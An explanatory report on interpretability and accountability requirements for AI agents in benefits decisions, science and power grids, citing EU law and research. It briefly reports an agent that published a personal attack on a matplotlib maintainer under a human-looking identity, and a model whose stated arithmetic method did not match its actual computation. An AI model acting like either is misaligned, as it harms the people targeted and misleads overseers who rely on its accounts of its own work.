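# Interpretability requirements for AI agents in law, scientific research and infrastructure

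## Agents, explanations and accountability

An AI agent is a system, usually with a large language model at its core, that pursues a goal over many steps by planning, calling tools and acting on the results. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand what caused a system's behavior, including by examining the model's internals. Organizations now use agents in law, scientific research and infrastructure, where someone may later have to answer for what an agent did. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, noted in a brief on interpretability that many laws and institutions rest on the assumption that whoever made a decision can explain it on request. A machine learning system may be unable to explain its decisions.

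Suppose a woman leaves a warehouse job and claims unemployment benefit. An AI agent at the benefits office reads her file, looks up her payroll record, searches the rules and drafts a letter refusing the claim on the ground that she quit without good cause. An official signs it. She will want to know which facts and which rule the office relied on. She may also want to know whether the outcome depended on something the letter leaves out, such as an old claim or her nationality.

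Nevada uses a Google AI system to help decide unemployment appeals. The system compares the transcript of a Zoom hearing with earlier cases and with state and federal law, then recommends a decision to an appeals referee, who checks it, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). An employee needs about three hours to produce a ruling by hand and the system needs about five minutes, according to The Nevada Independent's *Nevada agencies eye artificial intelligence to speed jobless claims, DMV queries*. One objection, made in a later opinion column in The Nevada Independent, is that a claimant who gets a wrong answer may never learn why.

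In a laboratory, an agent might take a hypothesis about a battery material, write the simulation code, run forty experiments and write the paper. A reviewer would ask how many experiments the agent ran before the one it reported, and why it left out the others. She would also want the provenance of each number, which is the record of the data and steps that produced it.

Operators have less time to decide on a power grid. For example, when one line has failed on a hot afternoon and a second is overheating, an agent might propose that the operator open one circuit breaker and close another to move the load elsewhere. If the operator agrees and a suburb loses power, an investigator will ask which measurements the agent had, whether it simulated the switching before proposing it, which alternatives it passed over, and what the operator could see on the screen when he approved it.

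### How an agent works

The language model inside an agent takes in text and produces text. The surrounding software turns the model into an agent. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as the reasoning engine of a larger system that also has memory, tools and a loop of action and feedback.

In the benefits case, a pass through the loop might begin with the software assembling a prompt from the instruction, a list of the available tools and the notes so far. The model then produces text that often begins with written step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) and ends with a request to use a tool, such as a search of the payroll database. The software runs the search, adds the result to the notes and starts the loop again with a longer prompt. The loop stops when the model produces a finished letter instead of another request, or when the software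 reaches a limit on steps. In many agents, the plan is also just text, a to-do list that the model wrote early on and receives again at every pass.

One attempt at a task, from the instruction to the final result, is a run. Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *From Features to Actions*, write what happens in it as a sequence, the trajectory:

$$(s_0, a_0, o_0, s_1, \ldots, s_T)$$

Here $s_t$ is the agent's internal state at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action it takes, and $o_t$ is the observation that comes back. For the benefits agent, $s_0$ contains the instruction and the claim file, $a_0$ is the payroll search, $o_0$ is the record the database returns, and $s_1$ is the file with that record added. The last state, $s_T$, contains the letter. A log is the stored record of a trajectory, and it nearly always leaves out part of the trajectory. It may keep every word that went into and came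 out of the model but not the numbers inside the model that produced the output.

Older research on explanation mostly dealt with simpler systems, such as a credit-scoring model that computes a score $y = f(x)$ from an application $x$. The explanation identifies the parts of $x$ that moved $y$. We can correctly explain each step of an agent's run in this way and still not know why the run went wrong. Suppose the payroll search returns two people with the same name and the agent picks the wrong one. Every later step is sensible given the notes. The letter gives March as the date of resignation because the notes do. That explanation is true but useless to the claimant, who needs to know about the mix-up several steps earlier and why nothing afterwards caught it.

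Zhu and colleagues give a schematic example in which a perception error at step $t$ narrows the reasoning at $t+2$, steers the tool choice at $t+4$ and becomes a visible failure only at $t+7$. An explanation therefore has to cover the whole trajectory, but methods that score the inputs to a single output do not. Chaduvula and colleagues list the kinds of questions to ask instead, such as why the agent chose a tool, why it gave up on a strategy, or why it failed to recover from an error.

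### Who answers to whom

Most writing on algorithmic accountability borrows its definition from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article about the European Union. The article treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can question the actor and judge the explanation, and the actor may face consequences. The forum is whoever is entitled to the explanation, which can be a court, a regulator, a journal, a grid operator or the person affected by the decision.

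Bovens included possible consequences in his definition of accountability, although some scholars would count reporting and debate as enough. He held that the possibility of a sanction separates an actor who must answer from one who merely provides information. He preferred the softer word "consequences" because an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone but still gets people redress. Under his definition, transparency alone is not accountability, because a benefits office could publish every log its agent produced without any particular forum being obliged to read one. *Transparent to whom?* concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience that can engage with the account and dispute it.

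Wieringa (2020), in *What to account for when accounting for algorithms*, collected 242 articles and sorted the core of them by Bovens's scheme. Her main amendment is that an algorithmic system has several actors and several forums at once. Decision makers, developers and users each owe an account, sometimes of one part of the system and sometimes of the whole, and Wieringa notes that each forum requires a different kind of explanation. In the benefits case the official who signed answers to the claimant, and then to an appeals tribunal, for this one refusal. The managers who bought the agent answer to auditors for the error rate they were willing to accept. The provider, the company that built the system, answers to the deployer, the agency that put it to use, for what the model does in general. (The law fixes some of these duties, and they differ a good deal by country and field.)

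An AI agent can produce explanations, but it cannot be the actor held accountable, because nothing that happens to it counts as a consequence. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) draws on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals to map the situations in which nobody can be held accountable. The agent's inability to face consequences is one of them, since no one can sue an AI system, jail it or make it feel remorse.

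Their test case is an agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework. After a maintainer of the Python library matplotlib rejected the agent's code contribution, it wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent used a human-looking identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person running it. During that time, even a perfect explanation of the agent's behavior would have had little effect on accountability, because nobody with anything to lose could be questioned.

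Nguyen and colleagues go further and argue that no amount of effort can achieve accountability in such configurations, though they accept that this holds only as long as the configuration stays the same. One of their interviewees pointed to the usual solution, which is to hold the owner liable, as when a dog bites someone. The first requirement for anyone deploying an agent is therefore that an identifiable person or organization be accountable for every run, which has little to do with the inside of the model.

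### Cause, justification and record

That person or organization is usually said to owe the forum an "explanation", a word that covers at least three different things. The political scientist Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, distinguishes them by saying that accountability involves "establishing facts", "assigning causality and responsibility", and applying standards to conduct and to the "reasons given".

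The record is what happened: the inputs, tool calls, results, approvals and times. The cause is what produced the behavior, in the sense that changing it would have changed the behavior. The justification is the set of reasons that make the decision right, or at least permissible, by the forum's standards. Each can exist without the other two, as the refusal letter illustrates.

If the letter cites the correct rule and applies it properly to true facts, its justification is sound. That justification may still have nothing to do with the cause of the decision, if the deciding factor was the file's resemblance to a batch of earlier refusals from the same employer. If the office kept no log, there is no record either.

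Suppose instead that the office kept a complete log, which shows the payroll search, three searches of the rules, two drafts, and the official's approval forty seconds after the second draft arrived. Nobody could then dispute what happened, but the log would not show why the second draft refused a claim that the first had allowed, or make the refusal lawful.

Suppose instead that the log is lost, and engineers run the same model on the same file many times, with and without the line that mentions an earlier claim. The model mostly refuses the claim when the line is included and almost never does when it is removed. The engineers have found a cause, at least of how the model tends to treat this file. That cause does not justify the refusal and may well be grounds for overturning it. The claimant still does not know whether the official read her file.

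Identifying a cause also depends on a model of the situation that somebody chose, so a forum can dispute the model as well as the conclusion. *Algorithmic Accountability in Context* (2021) gives three causal diagrams for the case of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona with a distracted safety driver on board. In one, the driver influences the car's path directly. In another, the driver influences it only through the software. In the third, the driver has no influence on the path and so is not one of the accountable parties.

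For many decisions, the justification is the only one of the three that a forum needs, because the claimant can check each reason against her own file. Courts likewise judge human officials on the reasons they give. But a justification is not enough when the stated reasons hide the real ones. If the claimant's nationality changed the outcome of the draft, the decision is discriminatory even if the letter's legal reasoning is sound, and reading the letter will not reveal the discrimination.

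*Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) instead proposes keeping records of the whole process, including organizational steps, using English administrative law as a guide. It argues that information about a model's workings may be unsuitable or irrelevant for some kinds of accountability. This approach seems right for finding out who approved what, and based on which documents. It would not answer the claimant's question about her nationality, because that question is about causes.

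### Faithful and plausible

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an explanation of a model's output plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the process that led the model to that output. An explanation can have either property without the other.

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be plausible but false. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the internal computation of one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as it added 36 and 59. Two paths worked in parallel, one estimating the rough size of the sum and the other determining its last digit, and together they produced 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

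The explanation also justified the answer, because carrying the 1 does show that 95 is correct. A teacher who wanted only to check the sum could accept it. It misleads only if someone takes it as the cause of the answer.

Anthropic suggests that the mismatch arises because a model learns to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic directly, without such a guide. Jacovi and Goldberg had described the general pattern five years earlier. Training a text generator on human explanations rewards plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness. The evidence from Claude is limited because the model is now old, the tracing captured only a fraction of the computation, and analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took hours of human work. One clear case is enough to show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful, but not how often this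 happens.

In arithmetic, a gap between a model's explanation and its actual reasoning is harmless. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here. A judge with no explanation at least knows that one is missing. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats plausibility as an incentive of the explainer and distinguishes explaining to assign blame from explaining to persuade. A benefits office defending its refusal of a claim has a strong incentive to persuade.

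Careful reading cannot show whether an explanation matches the model's process, since anyone who could tell by reading would not have needed the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue that tests of faithfulness should not rely on human judgment at all. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) keeps their distinction between plausible and faithful explanations and argues that any check must be able to refute the explanation, which means altering the supposed cause and seeing whether the behavior changes. Both works treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is always simpler than the process it describes, so it always leaves something out, and in practice it has to be faithful enough for the decision at hand.

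An agent's log allows a simple check that isn't possible with a single prediction. Chaduvula and colleagues point out that an agent's written reasoning is self-reported, and they recommend comparing each stated intention with the action and tool result that followed. Suppose a letter refusing a claim says the decision was based on a payroll record. If the log contains no payroll search, the explanation is false. If the log does contain the search, the agent had the record, but the record may not have affected the refusal. The only way to start testing that is to change the record and run the case again.

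## Working out who can demand an explanation and what it must contain

Whoever specifies an agent should first identify the people and bodies that can later ask about its work. For each one, the specification should record the questions it may ask, the proof it will accept and how soon it must have an answer. These entries determine what the agent has to produce. A buyer who works in the opposite order picks a tool with an explanation feature and then has to look for someone who will accept its explanations.

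The question should be written in the words the forum would use. "Did you read my doctor's letter before you refused me?" has an answer that someone can check, unlike "Is the system transparent?", and checking it requires the agent to record which documents it opened.

Forums also differ in what they accept as proof. A claimant can't do much with a log, while a tribunal wants the documents, and an auditor wants counts over thousands of cases and may not care about any single case.

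The deadline covers both how quickly an explanation must follow a request and how long after the agent's run someone may still request one. An official about to sign a letter cannot wait for an engineer, so the explanation he needs must arrive with the draft. A tribunal can wait for weeks, but it may ask a year later, after the office has replaced the agent and the provider has retired the model.

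### The benefits refusal, forum by forum

In this example, the benefits office is in an EU country, where the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies. The table works through its refusal letter for each of six forums.

| Forum | Its question | Proof it accepts | Answer due | What the agent and the office must produce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The official who signs | Is the draft right about the facts and the rule? | The payroll record and the rule, open beside the draft | Before he signs, within minutes | A draft that links each factual statement to its source and flags conflicts, such as two people with the same name |
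| The claimant | Why did you refuse me, and what would have changed the answer? | Reasons she can check against her own papers | In the letter itself; within one month of a GDPR request, or three in complex cases | A short account in plain words of the data used, the rule applied and the facts that would have led to payment |
| The appeals tribunal | Was the refusal lawful on the evidence the office had? | The file as it stood that day, and the official's testimony | On the date the tribunal sets, perhaps a year later | Dated copies of everything the agent retrieved, both drafts, and the name of the approver with the time of approval |
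| The data protection authority | Does the account given to the claimant match what the system did? | The log and the provider's documents, trade secrets included | On the date in the authority's order | The full log, in a form that allows comparison with the letter |
| The equality body | Did nationality change the outcome, for her or for others? | Repeated runs that change only the nationality; refusal rates by group | On the date the body sets | The same model version, able to run the same file again, and outcome counts |
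| The AI Act regulator | Does the system meet the legal requirements? | Technical documentation and logs | On a reasoned request; the office must report a serious incident immediately | Documentation from the provider, and logs from whoever holds them |

The equality body's row is the most expensive to satisfy, because the office cannot answer its question from a stored log, and repeated runs are little use if the provider has since replaced the model. The office therefore needs a contract term that keeps the old version available for as long as a claim can arrive. Asking for this term before signing is much cheaper than asking after a complaint.

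None of the six forums needs to look inside the model. Some might benefit from it, and a data protection authority could ask for it, but the office can use records, documents and repeated runs to answer most of what the forums are entitled to ask. If the office cannot fill a row, it has to change the agent, narrow the agent's task or keep that decision away from the agent.

### The right to an explanation in data protection law

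Claimants can rely on Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR. When an organization makes a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects on someone, that person can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it does.

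A mobile operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic. The agency went to court and claimed trade secrecy. It had told CK her score and said that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this was not enough, but the agency still disclosed nothing more.

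When CK tried to enforce the ruling, a Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what information the agency owed her. He said it had to give her the personal data it had processed, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. So that she could check this information, he added a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers. The court also noticed that the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, while the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to pay €10 a month, so the agency had apparently explained a different result.

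The Court of Justice held that CK could demand a concise and intelligible explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It also held that the agency had to explain any difference between the actual profiling and the result it had reported to her. The word "actually" rules out an account that is merely plausible, so the explanation must be faithful, in Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, as well as readable.

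The Court held that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough, and that the complexity of the operations does not excuse anyone from giving an explanation. For agents, the point about detailed descriptions is probably the more important one, because an office that answers a claimant with a 300-page log of prompts and tool calls has described every step without explaining anything to her.

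The judgment suggests a better form of explanation. For profiling like CK's, a court could accept a statement of how far a change in the personal data would have led to a different result, such as "If your employer had recorded a dismissal instead of a resignation, we would have paid." The agency can calculate this from a scoring formula, but an office using a language model has to test the change over repeated runs, because the same file can produce different letters. Until it has done so, anything the model writes about what would have changed its decision is only a guess.

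The Court held that a company cannot withhold everything by claiming trade secrecy, but that the affected person is not automatically entitled to see everything. The company must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides how much the person gets to see. Austrian law had, as a rule, excluded access wherever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule. A provider that forbids its customers to show logs to a regulator therefore makes it harder for them to comply.

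The Court did not adopt the Vienna expert's list, so nobody can treat those items as a statutory minimum. It also did not guarantee that CK could verify the explanation herself. Where the check depends on secrets or on other people's data, the authority or the court has to make it. This process can be slow. CK's case concerned a contract worth €10 a month, and more than five years passed between the first enforceable ruling and the Court's answer.

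An official signed the refusal letter, which is a further difficulty because Article 15(1)(h) is aimed at decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court treated a score as an automated decision in its own right when the lender drew strongly on it. The claimant can argue by analogy that the agent made the decision if the official approves every draft after forty seconds and never alters one, but the argument is weaker if he really does review them. She keeps the ordinary right to a copy of her data, and national administrative law will usually entitle her to reasons, but she has to turn to another statute for an account of what the AI system contributed.

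### What the AI Act requires

That statute is the EU's AI Act. It has no separate category for agents, and its rules for AI systems apply to them, as the European Commission confirms in its published Q&A on the Act. The heaviest duties fall on systems the Act classes as high-risk, mostly because their use is listed in Annex III. Those uses include deciding who is eligible for public benefits, helping judicial authorities research and apply the law, and serving as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water.

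The benefits agent stays on the list even if an official signs each letter. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human involvement as irrelevant to the classification, because it cannot change a system's purpose. The Act exempts from this classification some systems that do only narrow or preparatory work, but not if they profile people, and drafting the refusal would probably not count as merely preparatory.

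Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the current wording with the July 2026 changes marked. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events over their lifetime. The log must help to identify risks and allow monitoring in use, with traceability "appropriate to the intended purpose". The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified the result. For a benefits agent, it does not mention prompts, tool calls, retrieved documents or model versions. A buyer who wants these logged should write that into the contract.

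Article 13 covers transparency toward the deployer. The provider must design the system so that the deployer can interpret its output, and must supply instructions that state its accuracy, the known circumstances that affect that accuracy and, where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output. "Where applicable" is a large concession, because a provider whose system cannot help explain its output can apparently omit that item, as long as the deployer can still interpret the output well enough to use it properly.

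Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the system while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, interpret its output, override it and stop it. (The evidence on whether people given explanations actually manage this is discouraging.) Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority". The deployer must also monitor the system, tell people that a high-risk system is helping to decide about them, and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk.

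Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer, respectively, to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Technical documentation must be kept for ten years. An office that deletes its logs after six months may well meet the minimum but have no logs to show a tribunal that hears the appeal in month nine. The retention period must also be appropriate to the system's purpose, and the safer reading is that logs should be kept for as long as any forum in the table can still demand an explanation, subject to data protection limits on keeping personal data.

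Article 86 gives a person the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system from Annex III and affects the person legally, or in a similarly significant way, and she considers that effect to have an adverse impact on her health, safety or fundamental rights.

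Article 86 requires something different from *Dun & Bradstreet*. "Main elements of the decision" seems to mean the reasons that justify a decision more than the factors that caused it. An office might satisfy Article 86 by stating that an agent searched the records and drafted the letter, that an official reviewed it, and that the claim was refused because the claimant resigned without good cause. All of that could be true even if the claimant's nationality had tipped the agent's draft towards refusal. No court has yet decided how much "main elements" covers.

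Article 86 also applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right to an explanation. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society, takes this to mean mainly the GDPR, so Article 86 matters when a person has no such right under GDPR Articles 15 and 22. The benefits claimant would use the GDPR if the official simply approved the system's output, and Article 86 otherwise.

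### How unevenly the right covers law, research and infrastructure

In legal work, Article 86 can apply when a court uses an agent, but not when a law firm does. If a court uses an agent to research the law and apply it to the facts, the losing party may be able to demand an explanation. If her own law firm uses a similar agent to draft the losing argument, she has to rely on her contract and the rules of the profession, because the firm is not a judicial authority and its use of the agent falls outside the justice entry in Annex III. Procedural law separately governs what a court will accept as evidence from an agent.

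Annex III lists infrastructure, but Article 86 excludes it. A household in the blacked-out suburb therefore has no right under that article to ask the grid company what its agent did. The exception is perhaps defensible, since a switching order is hardly a decision about an individual, and a detailed public explanation could help an attacker. Infrastructure is also exempt from the fundamental rights impact assessment that public bodies must carry out before using other high-risk systems. The logging and oversight duties still apply, so the remaining forums are the regulator and the operator.

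Some grid agents may not be high-risk. Under the 2026 amendments, a component has a safety function when its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds that systems meant only for performance optimization, efficiency or convenience have no safety function, and that the provider determines the purpose. A provider could therefore describe its agent as a tool for cheaper power flows. But the definition also covers components whose failure endangers health, safety or property, and an agent that proposes which breakers to open would be hard to exclude from that category.

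Research has the least coverage. Article 2(6) exempts from the Act any AI system or model, along with its output, that was developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The exemption covers an agent built only for laboratory research, but not a general-purpose commercial agent that a chemist uses to simulate battery materials. However, Annex III doesn't list such simulations as a high-risk use, so the high-risk duties apply to neither agent. The demand for an explanation therefore has to come from journals, funders, universities and colleagues.

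### When these rules start to apply

Most of the EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 regulation, postponed the classification rules, the technical requirements and the duties of providers and deployers. These now start on 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety law regulates. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

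Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement did not affect, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026. It has little practical use so far, because the right applies only to high-risk systems, and the article that classifies systems as high-risk is among those postponed. A claimant could try to invoke the right now, but a court would have good reason to reject the claim until December 2027.

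If a high-risk system is already in use when the AI Act's rules start, the rules apply only once its design changes significantly. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits office that installs its agent in early 2027 and leaves the design alone may therefore have more than three years to comply. Until then, a claimant whose file got a genuine human review may have neither the GDPR right nor a usable right under the AI Act, while one whose official signed without reading has the GDPR right. An office can avoid leaving carefully reviewed claimants worse off by giving every claimant the fuller explanation.

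### When opacity loses the case

In addition to rights to an explanation, liability law can make a defendant pay for failing to provide information. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must transpose it by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. A manufacturer is liable for damage from a defective product whether or not it was careless. The injured person must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, and when the system is opaque, the defect and the causal link can be close to impossible to prove.

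Under Article 9 of the Directive, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an accessible and understandable way. Under Article 10, the court must presume that the product was defective if the defendant does not comply, or if the claimant shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The preamble mentions the case of a product that lacks legally required logging.

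The second stage applies when the defendant has disclosed everything and the claimant still doesn't understand what happened. If technical or scientific complexity makes the case excessively difficult for the claimant to prove, and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume that defect or link. According to the preamble, someone suing over an AI system does not have to explain the system's particular features to establish that difficulty.

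Suppose the grid agent's switching proposal sends a voltage surge into a street and starts a house fire. The owner sues the company that built the agent. If the company refuses to produce the logs, the court presumes a defect. If it produces forty gigabytes of logs and neither side's expert can say why the agent proposed the switching, the owner need only show that a defect was likely. The company may rebut the presumption, but it needs evidence of what the agent did and why, or of some other cause of the fire. Tracing the proposal to a faulty sensor would give the company a defense, and without such evidence it may have to pay for an accident its product did not cause.

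Even if the system is opaque, the owner must still meet the "likely" standard. The Directive also covers only death and injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. The benefits claimant lost only money, so she has no claim under it, and neither does the client whose lawyer's agent missed a precedent. The Commission had proposed a companion law on fault-based claims about AI, which might have helped people in her position, but announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

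An injured person generally has three years to bring a claim after learning of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer, and up to ten years after the product went on the market, or twenty-five for injuries that are slow to appear. The AI Act's minimum retention period for logs is much shorter, at six months. A manufacturer that deleted its logs on schedule no longer has them at its disposal, so it may escape the presumption for refusing to disclose, but it has also lost its best means of rebutting the other presumption.

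In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and Congress has not enacted a matching presumption for AI, but plaintiffs have long had strong powers of discovery. Federal Rule 26 lets a party demand relevant and proportionate material, which can include logs and internal tests. If the other side disobeys a discovery order, Rule 37 allows the court to treat the disputed facts as established. Refusing to disclose is therefore risky in both Europe and the United States. The two systems differ when the evidence has been disclosed but nobody can interpret it. For a design defect, many states expect the plaintiff to show that a reasonable alternative design existed, which is hard to do for a model with billions of parameters. Courts may let a jury infer a defect when an accident is of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, but they don't have to presume one just because the technology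 is complex.

US federal courts are also more lenient about lost logs. They can tell a jury to assume that missing electronic records were unfavorable only if they find that the party that lost the records meant to deprive the other side of them. American courts still disagree about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed, but this was an early ruling by a single trial court.

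Against a public body, an American claimant would more likely rely on the constitutional right to due process. Teachers in Houston did so when their school district rated them with a private company's secret algorithm and relied on the ratings in dismissals. In 2017 a federal court let the claim go forward because the teachers had no meaningful way to check their scores, and the district later settled. The court did not order the company to disclose its algorithm, but its ruling meant that the district might have to stop using the scores to fire people if the algorithm stayed secret.

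### When nobody answers, or the wrong person does

Every row in the table assumes that an identifiable person or organization will reply. *No One to Blame*, by Nguyen and colleagues, provides 20 diagnostic questions for testing that assumption. When the researchers applied them to the OpenClaw agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer, they found 17 of the 20 conditions that defeat accountability. The software passed through five layers of suppliers under an open-source license that disclaims liability at every step, and no central switch could turn the agent off.

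Several of the questions also apply to a benefits office. Is it clear which organization is accountable when more than one is involved? Does the person formally responsible have the authority to intervene? Will the arrangement still work after the system changes or someone else takes it over? Nguyen and colleagues also found that the professionals they interviewed often knew nothing of the accountability standards that applied to their own work, a gap that none of their 15 papers had described. A deployer can check in an afternoon whether its own staff know the standards that apply to them.

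Nguyen and colleagues' larger thesis is that effort cannot always achieve accountability. This is convincing for the agent itself, but it shows only that the agent is the wrong party to hold to account. They grant that new rules, redesigned liability or different incentives would resolve most of the other conditions, and that even in the hopeless cases the law can hold a human liable regardless of fault or forbid the deployment. They also concede that OpenClaw is the most autonomous agent on public record, so the high count may partly reflect their choice of case.

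Article 25 of the EU's AI Act already transfers a provider's duties to anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk. A benefits office that buys a general office agent and uses it to decide claims could therefore become the provider and have to write the technical documentation. The company that sold the agent must then cooperate and share what it knows, unless it clearly specified that the system must not be turned into a high-risk one. Buyers should check the terms of sale for this restriction, because it leaves them answerable for a system they may be unable to explain.

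Naming a person can also put the blame on someone who had little control over what happened. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called this the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Early accounts blamed the operators, who had misread the state of a stuck valve. A light on their panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, not that it had closed.

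The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona is a later example. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company. The safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

That case also raises an obvious objection to Elish, which is that the nearest human is sometimes at fault. The driver was looking at her phone, and a theory that always blamed people higher up would excuse real negligence. US accident investigators named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, but they also criticized the company for failing to supervise its drivers and guard against complacency. When blame is shared in this way, a good record helps to divide it.

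Another reply is that the law now protects the overseer, since the AI Act will require deployers to give her training, support and the authority to override. This protection is real, but the office can also cite her training certificate and job description as evidence that she had every power to stop the letter. Strict liability for the manufacturer is a stronger answer because it does not depend on anyone's carelessness, but it covers only the kinds of harm that the Directive lists.

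The procedure should also name the person who will answer to each forum and check whether she could have seen the problem from what was on her screen, had time to look and had the power to refuse. The official who must clear 200 letters a day does not have time to look, so the procedure should name the manager who set the quota instead.

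## Choosing between explanation, testing, proof and a simpler model

Some roles need no explanation from the agent. If a laboratory has an agent convert ten years of instrument files to a new format, a short script can check every number against the original. The benefits claimant, by contrast, has a legal right to reasons. Most roles lie between these extremes, and whoever specifies the agent can test it and count the failures, prove that it cannot do certain things, demand explanations, or replace it with a model simple enough to read. Researchers disagree about which of these options is needed for high-stakes decisions.

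### The case for a model people can read

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) proposed a rule that for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box if an interpretable model performs equally well. Rudin calls a model a black box if people cannot follow it, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. An interpretable model has a restricted form, such as a short list of if-then rules, that lets a person see how it gets from the facts to the result.

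Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is a trade secret. An algorithm called CORELS, trained on records from Broward County, Florida, produced a model that fits in one sentence. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offenses, and for anyone with more than three. The two models had similar error rates on the county's data.

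CORELS searches for the rule list $f$ that minimizes

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} 1[f \text{ misclassifies case } i] + \lambda \cdot \text{size}(f)$$

The first term is the share of the $n$ training cases that the list misclassifies, $\text{size}(f)$ is the number of rules, and $\lambda$ is the penalty for each rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point.

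Complexity also causes mistakes in the data entered into a model. If clerks mistype one answer in a hundred, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error. Rudin reports that typing errors in COMPAS forms have sometimes determined bail decisions.

The usual alternative is to keep the black box and add a second model that explains it. Rudin objects that the second model must sometimes be wrong, because if it always matched the black box, the black box would be unnecessary. If the two agree in 90% of cases, 10% of the explanations are wrong, and a defendant cannot tell whether hers is one of them. Even when the outputs match, the second model may have used different factors to reach them. The news organization ProPublica approximated COMPAS with a model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin thinks this did not follow, because age and criminal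 history correlate with race, so a model that uses race can approximate one that does not.

Rudin rejects the common assumption that a readable model must be less accurate, partly because of her work on predicting failures in New York City's power grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models let her team find and correct faults in the data, which included cable records from the 1890s, and the most accurate predictors in the end were simple ones.

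The best reply is that her evidence comes mostly from structured data, such as tables whose columns already have a clear meaning. The benefits agent reads letters, searches a rulebook and writes prose, and no short list of rules can do that. Her rule therefore would not forbid the agent as a whole, but it could still apply to parts of its work. For example, fixed rules and arithmetic often determine whether a person with a given work history qualifies for a payment. The office can leave that step to ordinary software and use the agent to find the facts and draft the letter. Even a readable rule can still give a wrong answer if it is applied to the wrong person's payroll record.

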